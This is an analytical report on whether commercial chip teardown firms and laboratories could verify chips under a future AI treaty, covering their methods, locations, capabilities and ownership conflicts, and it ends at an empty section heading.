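# Commercial Chip Reverse-Engineering Firms as Treaty Verification Contractors

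## What teardown firms do and what a treaty would ask of them

A teardown firm takes apart other companies' electronic products and computer chips and sells information about which parts are inside, who made them, by what process and at what cost. Chipmakers buy this work to study their competitors, and patent owners buy it to show that somebody is using their inventions. The same skills could serve a treaty limiting the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted proposals, and most of them face the same practical problem. After inspectors take a chip from a factory, somebody has to open it and report what it is, and two rival governments both have to accept the answer, even if it embarrasses one of them.

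In this report, "the treaty body" means the organisation that collects the samples, commissions the analysis and reports to the member states. "The inspected state" means the state whose factories or chips the treaty body checks.

### From wafer to circuit diagram

A factory makes chips by building many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cutting the wafer into pieces called dies, each with one copy of the circuit. The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom of the die, under a stack of metal layers that connects them. The die then goes into a package, a protective casing with electrical contacts. One package can hold several dies. In an AI chip, the main processor usually shares its package with stacks of fast memory from another manufacturer, so a report on "the chip" must specify which die it describes.

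*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how an analyst works back from the package to the circuit. The analyst first dissolves a plastic casing with acid or mills off a metal lid, then often destroys one sample by cutting straight down through it. This cross-section shows each layer's thickness and composition, which helps the analyst choose how to remove the layers from the next sample. During this removal, called delayering, the analyst strips the layers away one at a time with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam, and images each one with a scanning electron microscope, which uses electrons instead of light.

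The microscope images only a small area at a time, so software stitches the images together, lines up the layers and marks the wires, vertical connections and transistors. The analyst uses these marks to rebuild the circuit diagram, a step called circuit extraction. The result is a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them.

Errors can enter at several points as a chip is stripped and imaged. Karadağ and colleagues mention dust that hides features, and uneven milling that leaves residue in one spot and cuts through the layer in another. A badly chosen voltage or exposure time spoils the image. Thin, closely spaced wires are hard to tell apart, so the software may join separate wires or break a continuous one. Clean-up programs then correct the image using rules about how wide a wire should be, and people fix the remaining errors by hand. Karadağ and colleagues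 expect that manual correction to remain unavoidable.

Even an honest laboratory routinely edits its own evidence. This complicates treaty verification, because delayering destroys the die and leaves mostly images. The people who made those images also chose the settings, cleaned up the pictures and decided which regions to scan, and they could have swapped the sample. A second laboratory can only examine another die of the same design and lot, which is one reason to collect more than one chip. Karadağ and colleagues add that a perfect extraction takes several samples anyway, because mistakes in preparation are irreversible.

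The public literature also mostly covers older chips than those a treaty would be concerned with. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or process node, with a figure in nanometres, and smaller means newer. According to the same review, published work mostly concerns chips from 180 down to 28 nanometres, generations that entered production between 1999 and 2010. Only four publications deal with the finned transistors that came next, and none with the type now replacing them. Most AI chips are made on versions of a five-nanometre process run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Whatever expertise exists in reverse-engineering chips at that level seems to be mainly in company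 and government laboratories, whose methods outsiders cannot read about.

### What the firms sell and what a treaty needs

TechInsights, a Canadian company, is among the best-known chip reverse-engineering firms. Its service page, *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, describes services typical of the trade. Process analysis reconstructs the steps a factory used to make a chip, from printing patterns to etching layers. Circuit extraction recovers the chip's design. A high-level teardown may take weeks, and a full extraction several months.

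For patent support, the firm maps the wording of a patent claim to particular structures or circuits inside the chip, so that a client can use the result in court or in licensing talks. Firms also do cost teardowns. Yole Group's *Yole SystemPlus* page describes a method called Reverse Costing, in which analysts take the product apart, identify its technologies and suppliers, and feed these into in-house models that estimate manufacturing cost and selling price. The results are therefore estimates even when the measurements behind them are sound.

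A treaty body would come with questions of its own:

| Treaty question | Nearest commercial product | What the firm would still need |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of chip is this? | Teardown | A sample |
| Which company and process made the die? | Process analysis | Dies of known origin for comparison |
| Does the die match the declared design? | Circuit extraction, in part | The declared layout |
| Does it contain undeclared functions? | Circuit extraction, in part | The declared design, and experts to interpret the circuit |

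Teardown firms can already identify a chip's type in their ordinary commercial work. Scher and colleagues expect current AI chips to stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised blocks for multiplying matrices, both of which firms look for in a teardown.

Identifying a chip's origin is nearly as familiar a task for these firms. TechInsights offers to determine the process node, the transistor type and the foundry's fabrication techniques from layer measurements and materials. Identifying the manufacturer is then largely a matter of comparing those features with known chips. TechInsights' *How product manufacturers use competitive teardown analysis to reduce costs* reports a stock of more than 90,000 analysed dies, which a new laboratory would need years to match. Identifying the individual factory is harder. Scher and colleagues think that two or three plants probably run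 TSMC's five-nanometre process. If those plants follow the same recipe, a cross-section may not distinguish their chips, and inspectors would have to rely on seals and shipping records.

To check a die against its declared design, a teardown firm needs the design, which it does not normally have. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest public demonstration of such a check. One team made small changes to the layout files of four chips, built at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the other had to find every difference between the files and microscope images of the manufactured chips. The results were encouraging overall, but the searchers missed some changes on the smallest chips, according to *detecting manipulations in microchips*, an account from CASA, the researchers' own institute. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, thought that a microscope built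 for chip imaging and used in a clean room would have caught more. However, the searchers had the layout files throughout, and even the newest chip was several generations older than today's AI processors.

The layout file for those processors is a highly valuable trade secret. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect designers such as NVIDIA and manufacturers such as TSMC to resist any procedure that might reveal their methods. They also expect the companies' home states to treat a leak as an economic and perhaps a military risk. Giving the file to a teardown firm would not ease these concerns, because such firms make their living by explaining chips to the makers' competitors. A firm without the file could compare the sample with an earlier die that both states had accepted. That would show whether the two dies look alike,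 but not whether the accepted one complied with the treaty.

Undeclared functions are harder still to find. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a perfect match between a chip and its declared design is not enough when the designer is also under suspicion, because the design itself may contain the backdoor. The analyst therefore has to understand the circuit as well as copy it. Patent work is poor preparation for this, because a patent analyst looks for a feature the client has already described and can stop on finding it. A treaty analyst has to show that something is absent, which Harack and colleagues observe often requires an exhaustive search. In a leading chip, that means searching tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers.

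Limiting chips by performance can make the analyst's job easier, because the analyst may only need to work out how much arithmetic the die can do. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip to find its operations per clock cycle and measuring its clock speed separately. For a rougher estimate, they suggest comparing the chip with known ones. Both tasks are much closer to teardown firms' routine work than searching for hidden circuits is.

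### What proposals for AI verification say

The proposals differ on how far destructive analysis can go. Baker and colleagues are the more hopeful. They are mainly concerned with whether chips with built-in monitoring features can be trusted, and one of their options is to delayer, scan and verify the circuits of a random sample. They describe all of these steps as technically ambitious, but note that the semiconductor industry has established methods for this, developed for failure analysis (finding out why a chip broke) and intellectual-property litigation. They would first check that the manufactured layout matches the claimed layout, then that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed circuit.

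One proposal for speeding up teardowns is to process a chip's layers in parallel. For a chip with up to 100 layers, a laboratory could take a separate copy for each layer, strip each copy to a different depth and scan them all at once. It could also scan only the component that matters, such as a security module. Working in parallel would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a finished leading-edge chip. Known techniques for imaging an entire chip destroy it, and they consider even this feasible only in theory. They add that nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result on dozens of samples does not guarantee that the chips left in the factory are also clean.

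How much this last objection matters depends on how many chips a cheat has to alter. Suppose the treaty body draws 30 dies at random from a very large lot, and the analyst never misses an alteration. If one die in ten has been altered, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 percent. If one in 10,000 has been altered, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Harack and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that random inspection may constrain a cheat who has to modify many chips, but is no use where a single modified chip would do the damage. A treaty concerned with the mass production of forbidden chips mostly has to catch cheating that involves many chips, so the objection is weaker there.

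The proposals offer little guidance on who would do the cutting. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the verifier should be the rival state or a third party. They think the inspected side would more easily trust a third party not to steal information, though a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Harack and colleagues expressly take no position on whether an international institution should do the work.

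*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to an answer. It proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement them. It suggests using a small contingent of experts from each country, under strict information security, but doesn't specify whose microscopes they would use or what would happen if the two contingents interpreted the same image differently.

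The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates a technical body to coordinate the monitoring of chip production and leaves the methods to an annex not yet written. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is difficult to discern from the outside, which is the reason to open some. The draft names no laboratory to do this, but it gives the United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, a veto over the technical body's decisions. Either government could block the choice of laboratory if that choice counts as one of those decisions.

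### Four tests for an analyst

Anyone choosing an analyst, or judging the choice, can put four tests to the candidate.

A laboratory is competent if it can do the analysis the treaty requires, on chips of the relevant generation, with a known error rate. A good record in patent cases is some evidence of this, but only for the kinds of analysis that patent cases involve.

A teardown firm is independent if no owner, client or government with a stake in its findings can influence them. The stake can be commercial rather than political, as with a chipmaker that buys half of the firm's reports.

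Firms would have to keep confidential both the inspected state's designs and the treaty body's own information, such as which chips it sampled and what it suspects. Teardown firms know how to keep a client's secrets. TechInsights' *Product Development Services* listing advertises a "robust chain of custody", meaning a record of who held a sample and when, and rigorous conflict-of-interest policies. But much of these firms' usual business is selling information about what is inside other people's chips, and they could not do that with treaty samples.

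Acceptance means that both sides agree beforehand to treat the laboratory's findings as evidence, including findings that go against them. Unlike the other three tests, this one depends on the governments, so the laboratory cannot meet it by doing better work. Some existing treaties settle part of this agreement by approving designated laboratories, usually national ones, before any dispute arises.

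A teardown firm based in one of two rival states might have analysed hundreds of dies of the right generation, sell nothing to chipmakers or governments, and have never leaked a file. If it correctly reported that a die from the other state had twice the declared number of arithmetic units, that state's government could still reject the finding without disputing any of the images. The government might already have forbidden its companies to deal with the firm, as China has done with TechInsights.

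## Which firms and laboratories can do the work, and where they are

China's ban on TechInsights matters more because a treaty body probably has few similar firms to turn to for the newest AI chips. In North America and Europe, three companies have a plausible public claim to be able to analyse such a chip down to its transistors: TechInsights in Canada, SemiAnalysis in the United States and Yole Group in France. There are also firms in Japan, Taiwan and China, but none of those places is neutral between the United States and China.

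### What a laboratory needs for the newest chips

Companies use the word "teardown" for jobs of very different difficulty. In the simplest, an analyst opens a phone or a server, photographs the circuit boards, reads the markings on the chip packages and estimates what the parts cost. This takes modest equipment and a good price database. It is weak evidence for a treaty because a cheat can print any marking on a package, so a treaty analyst has to open the package and examine the die.

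The scanning electron microscope used during delayering can follow much of the wiring, but parts of a modern transistor are only a few nanometres across. To measure them, an analyst cuts out a slice with a focused ion beam, thin enough for electrons to pass through, and images it in a transmission electron microscope. The slice also gives off X-rays that show which elements it contains. Process analysis of the newest chips depends on these measurements.

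Working out what a chip can do requires a floor plan, which is a map of the die showing where the processor cores, memory and arithmetic blocks sit and how much area each takes up. A treaty that limits performance would rely heavily on floor plans, because an analyst can use them to count the arithmetic blocks without tracing every wire. A laboratory can be good at transistor measurements and have little experience with floor plans, or the reverse, and being able to do either doesn't mean it can extract circuits.

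### Canada: TechInsights

TechInsights grew out of MOSAID, an Ottawa memory-chip company. In the 1980s MOSAID began dissecting memory chips and writing reports that included their circuit diagrams, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*. It spun the business off in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights. TechInsights says it started with custom projects for individual clients, then realised it could resell the resulting material to others as reports. Its archive of analysed dies is largely a by-product of the decision to do so.

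TechInsights combined with Chipworks, a competitor also based in Ottawa, in 2016, and the two finished merging in 2017. Between 2019 and 2021 it bought several companies, which added market research and price data. The Ottawa Business Journal reported that TechInsights employed about 200 people in the Ottawa region and another 200 elsewhere when it bought one of them, VLSI Research of San Jose. Those figures cover the whole company, so the number of people who prepare and image dies is smaller.

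TechInsights has offices in Washington, Denver, Seoul and Tokyo, among other cities. But it performs its teardowns in Ottawa and Warsaw, according to its *Modern Slavery, Forced Labor, Child Labor, and Human Trafficking Statement for 2025* (2025), a disclosure that British and Canadian law requires. A treaty body should care more about where the laboratories are than where the offices are, because the laboratories will hold the samples, and officials with a court order could seize them there. Canada and Poland are both members of NATO, so sending a die to Warsaw instead of Ottawa would do little to reassure China.

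TechInsights has the strongest public record on AI chips. In April 2025, it announced early findings from a teardown of NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, a processor for AI data centres (TechInsights, 2025). It named the South Korean company SK hynix as the supplier of the high-bandwidth memory and identified the TSMC packaging method that joins the parts. In November, TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) covered the processor die itself, using scanning and transmission electron microscopes to examine its structure and materials from the transistors up through the wiring. The seven months between the two publications reflect a commercial schedule, so a treaty body would want to ask TechInsights how fast its laboratory could work for an inspector.

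The company has since analysed chips made on newer processes. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark, TSMC 3nm) Process Analysis* (2026) applies the same analysis to a chip made on TSMC's three-nanometre process and used in a desktop AI computer. For the TechInsights webinar *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, its engineers analysed an Intel laptop processor and a Samsung phone processor that use the newest type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel. The academic papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed do not cover these transistors.

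All of these are process analyses, so a treaty body that wanted circuit extraction for a current accelerator should ask TechInsights for an example of that work on a chip of similar size and age.

TechInsights also offers a newer service that tests AI servers and accelerator cards in its own laboratory, measuring performance, power and heat without relying on the maker's figures. This may be useful to a treaty, because an inspector enforcing a performance limit needs to know both what is on the die and how fast it runs, and one contractor could supply both. However, that contractor could also get both wrong, or be pressured over both.

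### United States: SemiAnalysis and the contract laboratories

SemiAnalysis, a research company best known for its newsletter on chips and data centres, announced its own laboratory on 14 June 2026, the SemiAnalysis Teardown Engineering & Evaluation Lab (STEEL). Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the company had spent the previous year and a half building it in Oregon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* places it in Hillsboro, where Intel develops its manufacturing processes. Hillsboro is a good place to hire people who know how advanced chips are made, but a treaty body would want to know which of the laboratory's staff used to work for Intel.

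DAC's conference listing *Semi Analysis* describes a laboratory with tools for mechanical and chemical sample preparation, two kinds of ion beam, X-ray tomography to see inside a package before opening it, and several electron microscopes. One of the microscopes corrects for distortion in its lenses, which gives it the resolution to study individual transistors. In the same conference session, the STEEL team was to trace data from an AI accelerator's matrix-multiplying units through its memory to the floor plan of the die. An inspector would do similar work to estimate a chip's arithmetic capacity.

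STEEL has published little so far. Its first published teardown compared the Kirin 9030, a Huawei smartphone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, with a cheap phone chip from TSMC. Both chips were made on seven-nanometre-class processes, at least a generation behind those used for current AI accelerators. Ahmad and Wagner say that the laboratory has already been paid for teardowns of advanced data-centre chips, including a stack that joins an optical chip to an electronic one. That experience is relevant, but the results belong to clients and outsiders can't inspect them.

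The Kirin teardown also showed that a young laboratory lacks its own records of older chips. SemiAnalysis had never taken apart the chip's predecessor, so it used a die photograph from an outside source, Kurnal, for the comparison. That is reasonable for a newsletter that credits its pictures, but in a treaty dispute the other government's lawyers would ask who Kurnal was, where the photographed chip came from and who had handled it.

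The United States also has contract laboratories that find out why chips fail. They own many of the same ion beams and microscopes as teardown firms, but they lack practice with unknown chips, because clients often give them a broken chip's layout and a good idea of where the fault lies. They may still suit a treaty better than teardown firms in one respect, because they are used to comparing a die with its owner's confidential design and don't sell what they learn to the owner's competitors. However, they depend on chipmakers for business, which is a reason for caution when they inspect a customer's chip.

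### France and Spain

Yole Group formed when a market-research company, Yole Développement, and a teardown company, System Plus Consulting, combined under one name. The group is based near Lyon and employs more than 150 people, many of whom study markets rather than chips. The teardown company, now called Yole SystemPlus, is in Nantes.

Yole Group's laboratory in Nantes removes packages, delayers dies, cuts cross-sections and analyses materials, and Yole Group says that it carries out every step in-house. The company advertises its cost estimates most, and its cost models need these measurements because the price of a die depends on how many steps went into making it. Its workshop in Austin, Texas, opens devices and estimates their costs, concentrating on phones, wearables and smart-home devices.

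Yole Group's *NVIDIA GB10 APU TSMC CoWoS-R* describes a study of the three-nanometre desktop AI chip that TechInsights also analysed. The study included delayering, X-ray views, both kinds of electron microscopy and a floor plan. Two companies in different countries have therefore separately taken apart the same model of advanced NVIDIA chip, and both sell their results. A treaty body could buy and compare the two reports as a cheap first check on how well commercial laboratories agree. The comparison would be imperfect, because the companies presumably bought their chips separately and either could have seen the other's published findings.

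Texplained, also in France, does narrower work that is closer to the hardest treaty question, whether a chip contains undeclared functions. It audits chips for security weaknesses, searches them for backdoors and investigates copied designs, according to Power Systems Design's *Texplained launches new chip reverse-engineering lab*. Its clients include chipmakers and government organisations. It also wrote ChipJuice, software that recovers a chip's circuits from microscope images of its layers, and planned to start selling it in 2019, according to eeNews Europe's *Analysis tool reads through chips' architectures*. A laboratory elsewhere could therefore cut and image a chip itself, then use Texplained's software to extract the circuits. However, the security chips that hackers target tend to be small and made on older processes, so success with them would not show that the method works on a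 large AI processor.

Alter Technology France, another European laboratory, offers construction analysis, reverse analysis, failure analysis and destructive physical analysis under contract, though it is not an obvious choice for a leading-edge chip. In destructive physical analysis, which is common in buying parts for spacecraft, the laboratory cuts open a few components from a delivered lot to judge the rest. Treaty sampling would work in much the same way, so a laboratory used to this procedure may need less training in record-keeping than one that mostly serves rival chipmakers and patent lawyers.

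IMB-CNM, a public microelectronics institute in Barcelona, has a reverse-engineering laboratory that mainly checks what the institute's own clean room produces, but also takes work from outside companies and research centres. Public ownership might appeal to governments that distrust private contractors. But research clean rooms don't make three-nanometre processors, so the institute would have to show that it can reverse-engineer one.

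### Japan, Taiwan and China

East Asia also has an established chip analysis trade. In Japan, TechanaLye and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions are known from press reports on the parts in new phones and their prices, while LTEC works for patent owners. A treaty body considering any of them should first find out whether the firm delayers dies itself or sends that work elsewhere, since a firm with good price data might still lack the necessary microscopes.

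The Taiwanese laboratories MA-tek, iST and MSSCorps sell materials and failure analysis to the local chip industry, which includes TSMC, the world's leading manufacturer of AI processors. They routinely examine very recent chips, which makes them technically attractive, but a finding about a TSMC chip could be a finding about an important customer or neighbour. Beijing also claims Taiwan and would be unlikely to treat a laboratory there as a foreign third party. Taiwanese analysis companies have also run branch laboratories in mainland China, so a treaty body would need to know exactly which laboratory would receive its samples.

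China has its own commercial reverse-engineering firms, including Beijing-based Cellix (芯愿景). The United States would object to a Chinese firm working alone for much the same reasons that China objects to TechInsights. A Chinese laboratory might be more useful if it and a Western one both examined split samples, because either government would find it difficult to dismiss results on which the two agreed. The Chinese laboratory would first have to show that it can handle dies of the same generation as the Western one can, since otherwise a disagreement might only reflect a less capable microscope.

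### Laboratories that don't sell teardowns

Chipmakers may have the best skills for this work, because they have to examine their own dies to fix manufacturing problems and they know what every layer should look like. Jason Abt, TechInsights' chief technology officer, told the Ottawa Business Journal that many of the company's customers could do its work themselves but that it would not be cost-effective. Abt has an interest in saying so, but the existence of TechInsights' business supports the point. Chipmakers would have a conflict of interest as treaty contractors, because each of them either makes the chips under inspection or competes with the company that does.

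Defence laboratories and their contractors also reverse-engineer chips, largely to check that components bought for weapons and other sensitive systems are genuine. Little of this work is public, so outsiders can't tell how many could reverse-engineer a current AI processor. If a treaty designates national laboratories, they will probably come mainly from this group.

Universities are more open, but their tools are not ready to produce evidence. Karadağ and colleagues, who work in Bochum, Germany, tried to reproduce two decades of research using its published software and data. Only 31 of the 187 papers claimed to provide any, and the team could reproduce at least some key results for seven. Most of the other findings could not be checked, so they may still be right, but a treaty body can't assemble a working laboratory from published papers. Universities would be more useful for training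 analysts and testing the contractors' software.

The table lists the commercial and public laboratories in North America and Europe. A laboratory marked "to be shown" in the last column would need to demonstrate its ability before a treaty body could rely on it.

| Organisation | Headquarters | Laboratory sites | Main services | Most advanced public example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Ottawa, Canada | Ottawa; Warsaw | Process analysis, circuit extraction, patent support, performance tests | NVIDIA B200 (AI accelerator); phone and laptop chips of the two-nanometre class |
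| SemiAnalysis (STEEL) | United States | Hillsboro, Oregon | Process analysis, floor plans, packaging | Huawei Kirin 9030 (phone chip, seven-nanometre class) |
| Yole Group | Near Lyon, France | Nantes; Austin (devices only) | Process analysis, floor plans, cost | NVIDIA GB10 (desktop AI chip, three-nanometre) |
| Texplained | France | France | Circuit extraction, backdoor searches | To be shown |
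| Alter Technology France | France | France | Construction, reverse and failure analysis | To be shown |
| IMB-CNM | Barcelona, Spain | Barcelona | Patent and failure analysis | To be shown |

### Why there are so few

In SemiAnalysis's announcement of STEEL, Ahmad and Wagner blamed the shortage on TechInsights, writing that it had enjoyed "virtually no credible competition for decades" and had underinvested in equipment as a result. SemiAnalysis is a new rival to TechInsights, and the same article invites readers to commission a teardown from it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the history. TechInsights itself remembers Chipworks, which was around until 2016, as a strong competitor. Yole has been active since then, and its work on the GB10 looks like credible competition, at least in process analysis.

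Still, the claim is closer to the truth for the decade after the merger. When the investment firm Oakley Capital agreed to buy a majority of TechInsights, its listed affiliate, Oakley Capital Investments, wrote in *Epiris' AXIO Group nets 5x return from sale of TechInsights* that Chipworks was the company's main competitor. It also told shareholders that the specialised staff, proprietary equipment and technical library created "significant barriers to entry". A buyer praising its investment and a rival attacking an incumbent have opposite reasons to talk about TechInsights' dominance, yet they describe much the same market.

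Because of the merger, a future treaty body can no longer have two substantial Ottawa firms examine dies from the same lot and check each other's results. Both were subject to the same Canadian laws, but they had separate managers and archives and good reason to catch each other's mistakes.

The small size of the market probably deters new firms as much as anything else does. TechInsights, including Chipworks, had revenue of about $45 million in 2016 and earned $12.6 million before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, according to Oakley Capital Investments. Those figures are a decade old and the company has grown since, but they describe the leading firm just after it had absorbed its main competitor. One of the most advanced transmission electron microscopes can cost several million dollars, and equipping and staffing a laboratory like STEEL plausibly costs tens of millions.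 Few investors would spend that much to compete with an established company in a market of this size.

SemiAnalysis could do it partly because it already had another business. Ahmad and Wagner say that it has more revenue than TechInsights and no outside investors. SemiAnalysis also sells research, so its revenue is a poor guide to how the two laboratories compare. Its example suggests that new suppliers may appear as sidelines of companies that already have money and customers, or with public funds.

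STEEL is the best recent evidence of what it would take to create a laboratory for a treaty, perhaps in a neutral country. It went from the start of building to a first public report in about eighteen months, with an existing company behind it and a site in one of the world's best places to hire chip engineers. For an international laboratory, eighteen months looks like a minimum, because the parties would also have to agree on a host country, recruit staff acceptable to both sides and obtain equipment that may need export licences. The laboratory would still lack an archive of known dies unless the treaty obliged manufacturers to supply one.

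### How many suppliers a treaty body could count on

If the treaty body wants to identify an AI accelerator, name its probable manufacturer and map the main blocks on the die, at least three firms are reasonable candidates: TechInsights, Yole and SemiAnalysis. TechInsights has the clearest public evidence of its ability. Yole has shown similar methods on a desktop chip made with a newer process than the B200's, but outsiders have to take SemiAnalysis's best work on trust. The Taiwanese laboratories very likely have the equipment, and one or more firms in Japan or China may also be able to do the work.

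No firm or laboratory appears to have publicly demonstrated that it can recover the entire circuit of a leading-edge accelerator and certify that nothing is hidden in it. TechInsights and Texplained sell circuit extraction, and a firm may have done more for a private client than it can disclose, but a treaty can't rest on a capability that nobody has shown to both sides.

The three leading candidates and the smaller laboratories in France and Spain are all in the United States or allied countries. Singapore may be the most promising alternative. It has a chip industry and good working relations with both powers, and researchers at its Nanyang Technological University have published work on the automated analysis of chip images. Switzerland, with its diplomatic tradition, and India, with its many chip designers, are other possibilities. In all three countries, a treaty body would be looking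 for a laboratory that has already delayered a recent die, and a good university or a busy design office would only be a starting point for building one.

The shortage becomes severe once governments object to particular firms. China has already barred its companies from dealing with TechInsights, and it would have little reason to prefer a laboratory in Oregon that opened with a critical study of a Huawei chip. That would leave only one of the three firms, Yole, with its laboratory in Nantes, but split samples need at least two laboratories.

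## Owners and clients: finding conflicts of interest

Yole may be the only one of the three leading firms that China would accept when a treaty is signed, and a sale to a buyer China distrusts could immediately change that. Whoever hires a firm therefore has to find out who owns it and who pays it, and keep checking for as long as the contract runs. TechInsights is a good worked example because its owners have published a fair amount about it and may be about to sell it.

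### Following TechInsights up the chain

The search starts with the company that will sign the contract and the company that owns the laboratory, which may not be the same. It then moves up through the shareholders until it reaches named people, a government, or investors too scattered to control the company.

Private-equity funds complicate this because the manager picks the directors of the companies a fund buys, but the fund's investors receive most of the profit. The manager buys the companies with money from investors such as pension funds and aims to sell them at a profit some years later. A treaty body would want to know about the manager, the investors and any lenders, who can sometimes take over a company that falls behind on its debts.

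Until early 2017, TechInsights belonged to AXIO Group, a portfolio company of Electra Private Equity, a listed British investment company managed by Epiris, according to Sharecast's *Electra Private Equity collects £26m from TechInsights sale* (2017). The private-equity manager Oakley Capital then bought a majority stake through its Fund III, as Oakley Capital Investments' *Completion of TechInsights Acquisition* (2017) records. The fund was expected to invest $49.9 million, according to the press release in Media Mergers' *Epiris’ AXIO Group nets 5x return from sale of TechInsights to Oakley*. AXIO's chief executive, Henry Elkington, invested alongside the fund and was to become chairman of TechInsights.

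In December 2021, Oakley announced that Fund III had agreed to sell its stake in TechInsights, and the deal closed in March 2022. The main buyer was Oakley's own Fund IV, which took a majority alongside TechInsights' managers and the growth funds of CVC, a much larger investment firm. According to CVC, Fund III made about 18.8 times its money before fees.

An official who checked only for the name "Oakley" would have missed that a different group of investors now backed the company and that a second manager had bought in. The two firms' public statements describe Fund IV's stake only as a majority. A treaty body would need the exact shares and the shareholders' agreement, because a minority investor can often appoint a director or block a major decision.

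It should also ask for the loan agreements. At the end of 2025, the average company in Oakley's portfolio had net debt of 4.1 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to DirectorsTalk's *Oakley Capital Investments posts solid 2025 performance and expands AI-focused strategy*. TechInsights' ratio may be much higher or lower.

### Is TechInsights being sold?

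In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis wrote that TechInsights' private-equity owners were selling it. SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights, and Ahmad and Wagner presented the sale as an awkward moment for the company, so the claim needs support from another source.

There is some circumstantial evidence that Fund IV may sell its stake soon. Oakley Capital Investments, the listed company that invests in Oakley's funds, was aiming for three to five sales within twelve months, according to Quartr's *Oakley Capital Investments (OCI) H2 2025 earnings summary*. By June, Fund IV had owned its stake for more than four years, and Fund III had sold after slightly less than five.

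But there is no public sign that a sale has gone through. The manager, Oakley Capital, still marked the investment as current on its TechInsights page in August 2026. On 27 August, the research firm QuotedData listed TechInsights as a portfolio company in a note that Oakley Capital Investments had paid for.

In October, the listed company announced a different sale that is easy to mistake for this one. According to Oakley Capital Investments' *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update* (2026), it had agreed to sell outside buyers part of its interests in five Oakley funds, including 23 percent of its interest in Fund IV. That sale covered interests in the funds, not the companies the funds own. As of early December 2026, the rival's report of a TechInsights sale is plausible, but Oakley does not appear to have confirmed it, and no buyer's name has become public.

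When the October deal closes, new investors will have an indirect financial interest in TechInsights, while Fund IV remains the direct owner. Such investors normally have no say in how a company is run, so they are a smaller worry than a new majority owner. But if one of them were an arm of a member state, that state would profit from the treaty's contractor, and a list of TechInsights' direct shareholders would not show it.

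### A planned exit and a long treaty

Private-equity funds usually have a fixed life, often about ten years, and their managers must eventually sell the companies they buy to repay investors. Arms-control treaties can last for decades. If each owner keeps a teardown firm for five years, the firm will have four owners during a twenty-year treaty, and the governments will have been able to vet only the first before signing.

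The next owner could be another fund, a market-data company, a chipmaker or an investor with state money behind it. For example, Canyon Bridge, an investment firm with ties to Chinese state investors, bought the British chip designer Imagination Technologies for £550 million in 2017. It later hired a bank to explore a sale, according to Private Equity Wire's *Canyon Bridge looking to sell chipmaker Imagination Technologies*, which cites a Bloomberg report. The fund was nearing the end of its term, and demand for AI technology was likely to raise the price. A teardown firm's owner could sell for the same reasons, even at a bad time for a treaty.

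Selling a treaty contractor creates a risk even if the eventual buyer is harmless, because serious bidders expect to look at its contracts, customers and technology before they make an offer. A chipmaker could bid, learn which chips the treaty body had been sampling, and then drop out. The contractor would have to keep treaty records away from bidders, although they will reasonably ask about a contract that brings in a good part of the revenue.

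The treaty body can reserve the right to end the contract if it objects to a new owner, but so few laboratories can do the work that it may not find a replacement.

### Founder-owned and listed laboratories

SemiAnalysis has no outside investors, so no fund is pressing it to sell by a certain date, though its founder, Dylan Patel, could sell at any time. Because the company is private, a treaty body would depend on SemiAnalysis for almost all its information about the company's shareholdings, debts and large customers.

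A founder-led firm also depends heavily on one person's judgement and reputation. SemiAnalysis publishes opinions on export controls and on the progress of Chinese chipmaking, and its first teardown report used a Huawei chip to discuss both. This is not improper, but a company that has told its readers how far behind Chinese factories are would be embarrassed if a treaty sample showed that they had caught up. A Chinese official could reasonably question how thoroughly the company would look for such evidence.

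The Taiwanese laboratories MA-tek, iST and MSSCorps are publicly traded, which makes them easier to investigate. Their annual reports identify the largest shareholders and disclose dealings with related companies. Listed companies also commonly report how much of their revenue comes from their biggest customers, though often under a label such as "Customer A". A treaty body would want the real names, because one of these customers may well make the chips it wants to inspect.

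Some Chinese laboratories are publicly traded too. Wintech Nano, a failure-analysis company in Suzhou, joined Shanghai's STAR Market in 2025, and its founder, Li Xiaomin, is the controlling shareholder. The annual reports of listed Chinese companies name the ten largest shareholders and identify the state-owned ones, so an outsider can often learn more about who owns a listed Chinese laboratory than about who owns SemiAnalysis. Knowing who owns a laboratory isn't enough, however, because a government can influence a company in which it holds no shares.

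A laboratory listed on a stock exchange can also change owners, because anyone can buy its shares. A bank or broker may hold those shares for someone else. Filings come out only at fixed intervals, so a treaty body should require the laboratory to report any large change of ownership as soon as it learns of one.

### What clients pay for

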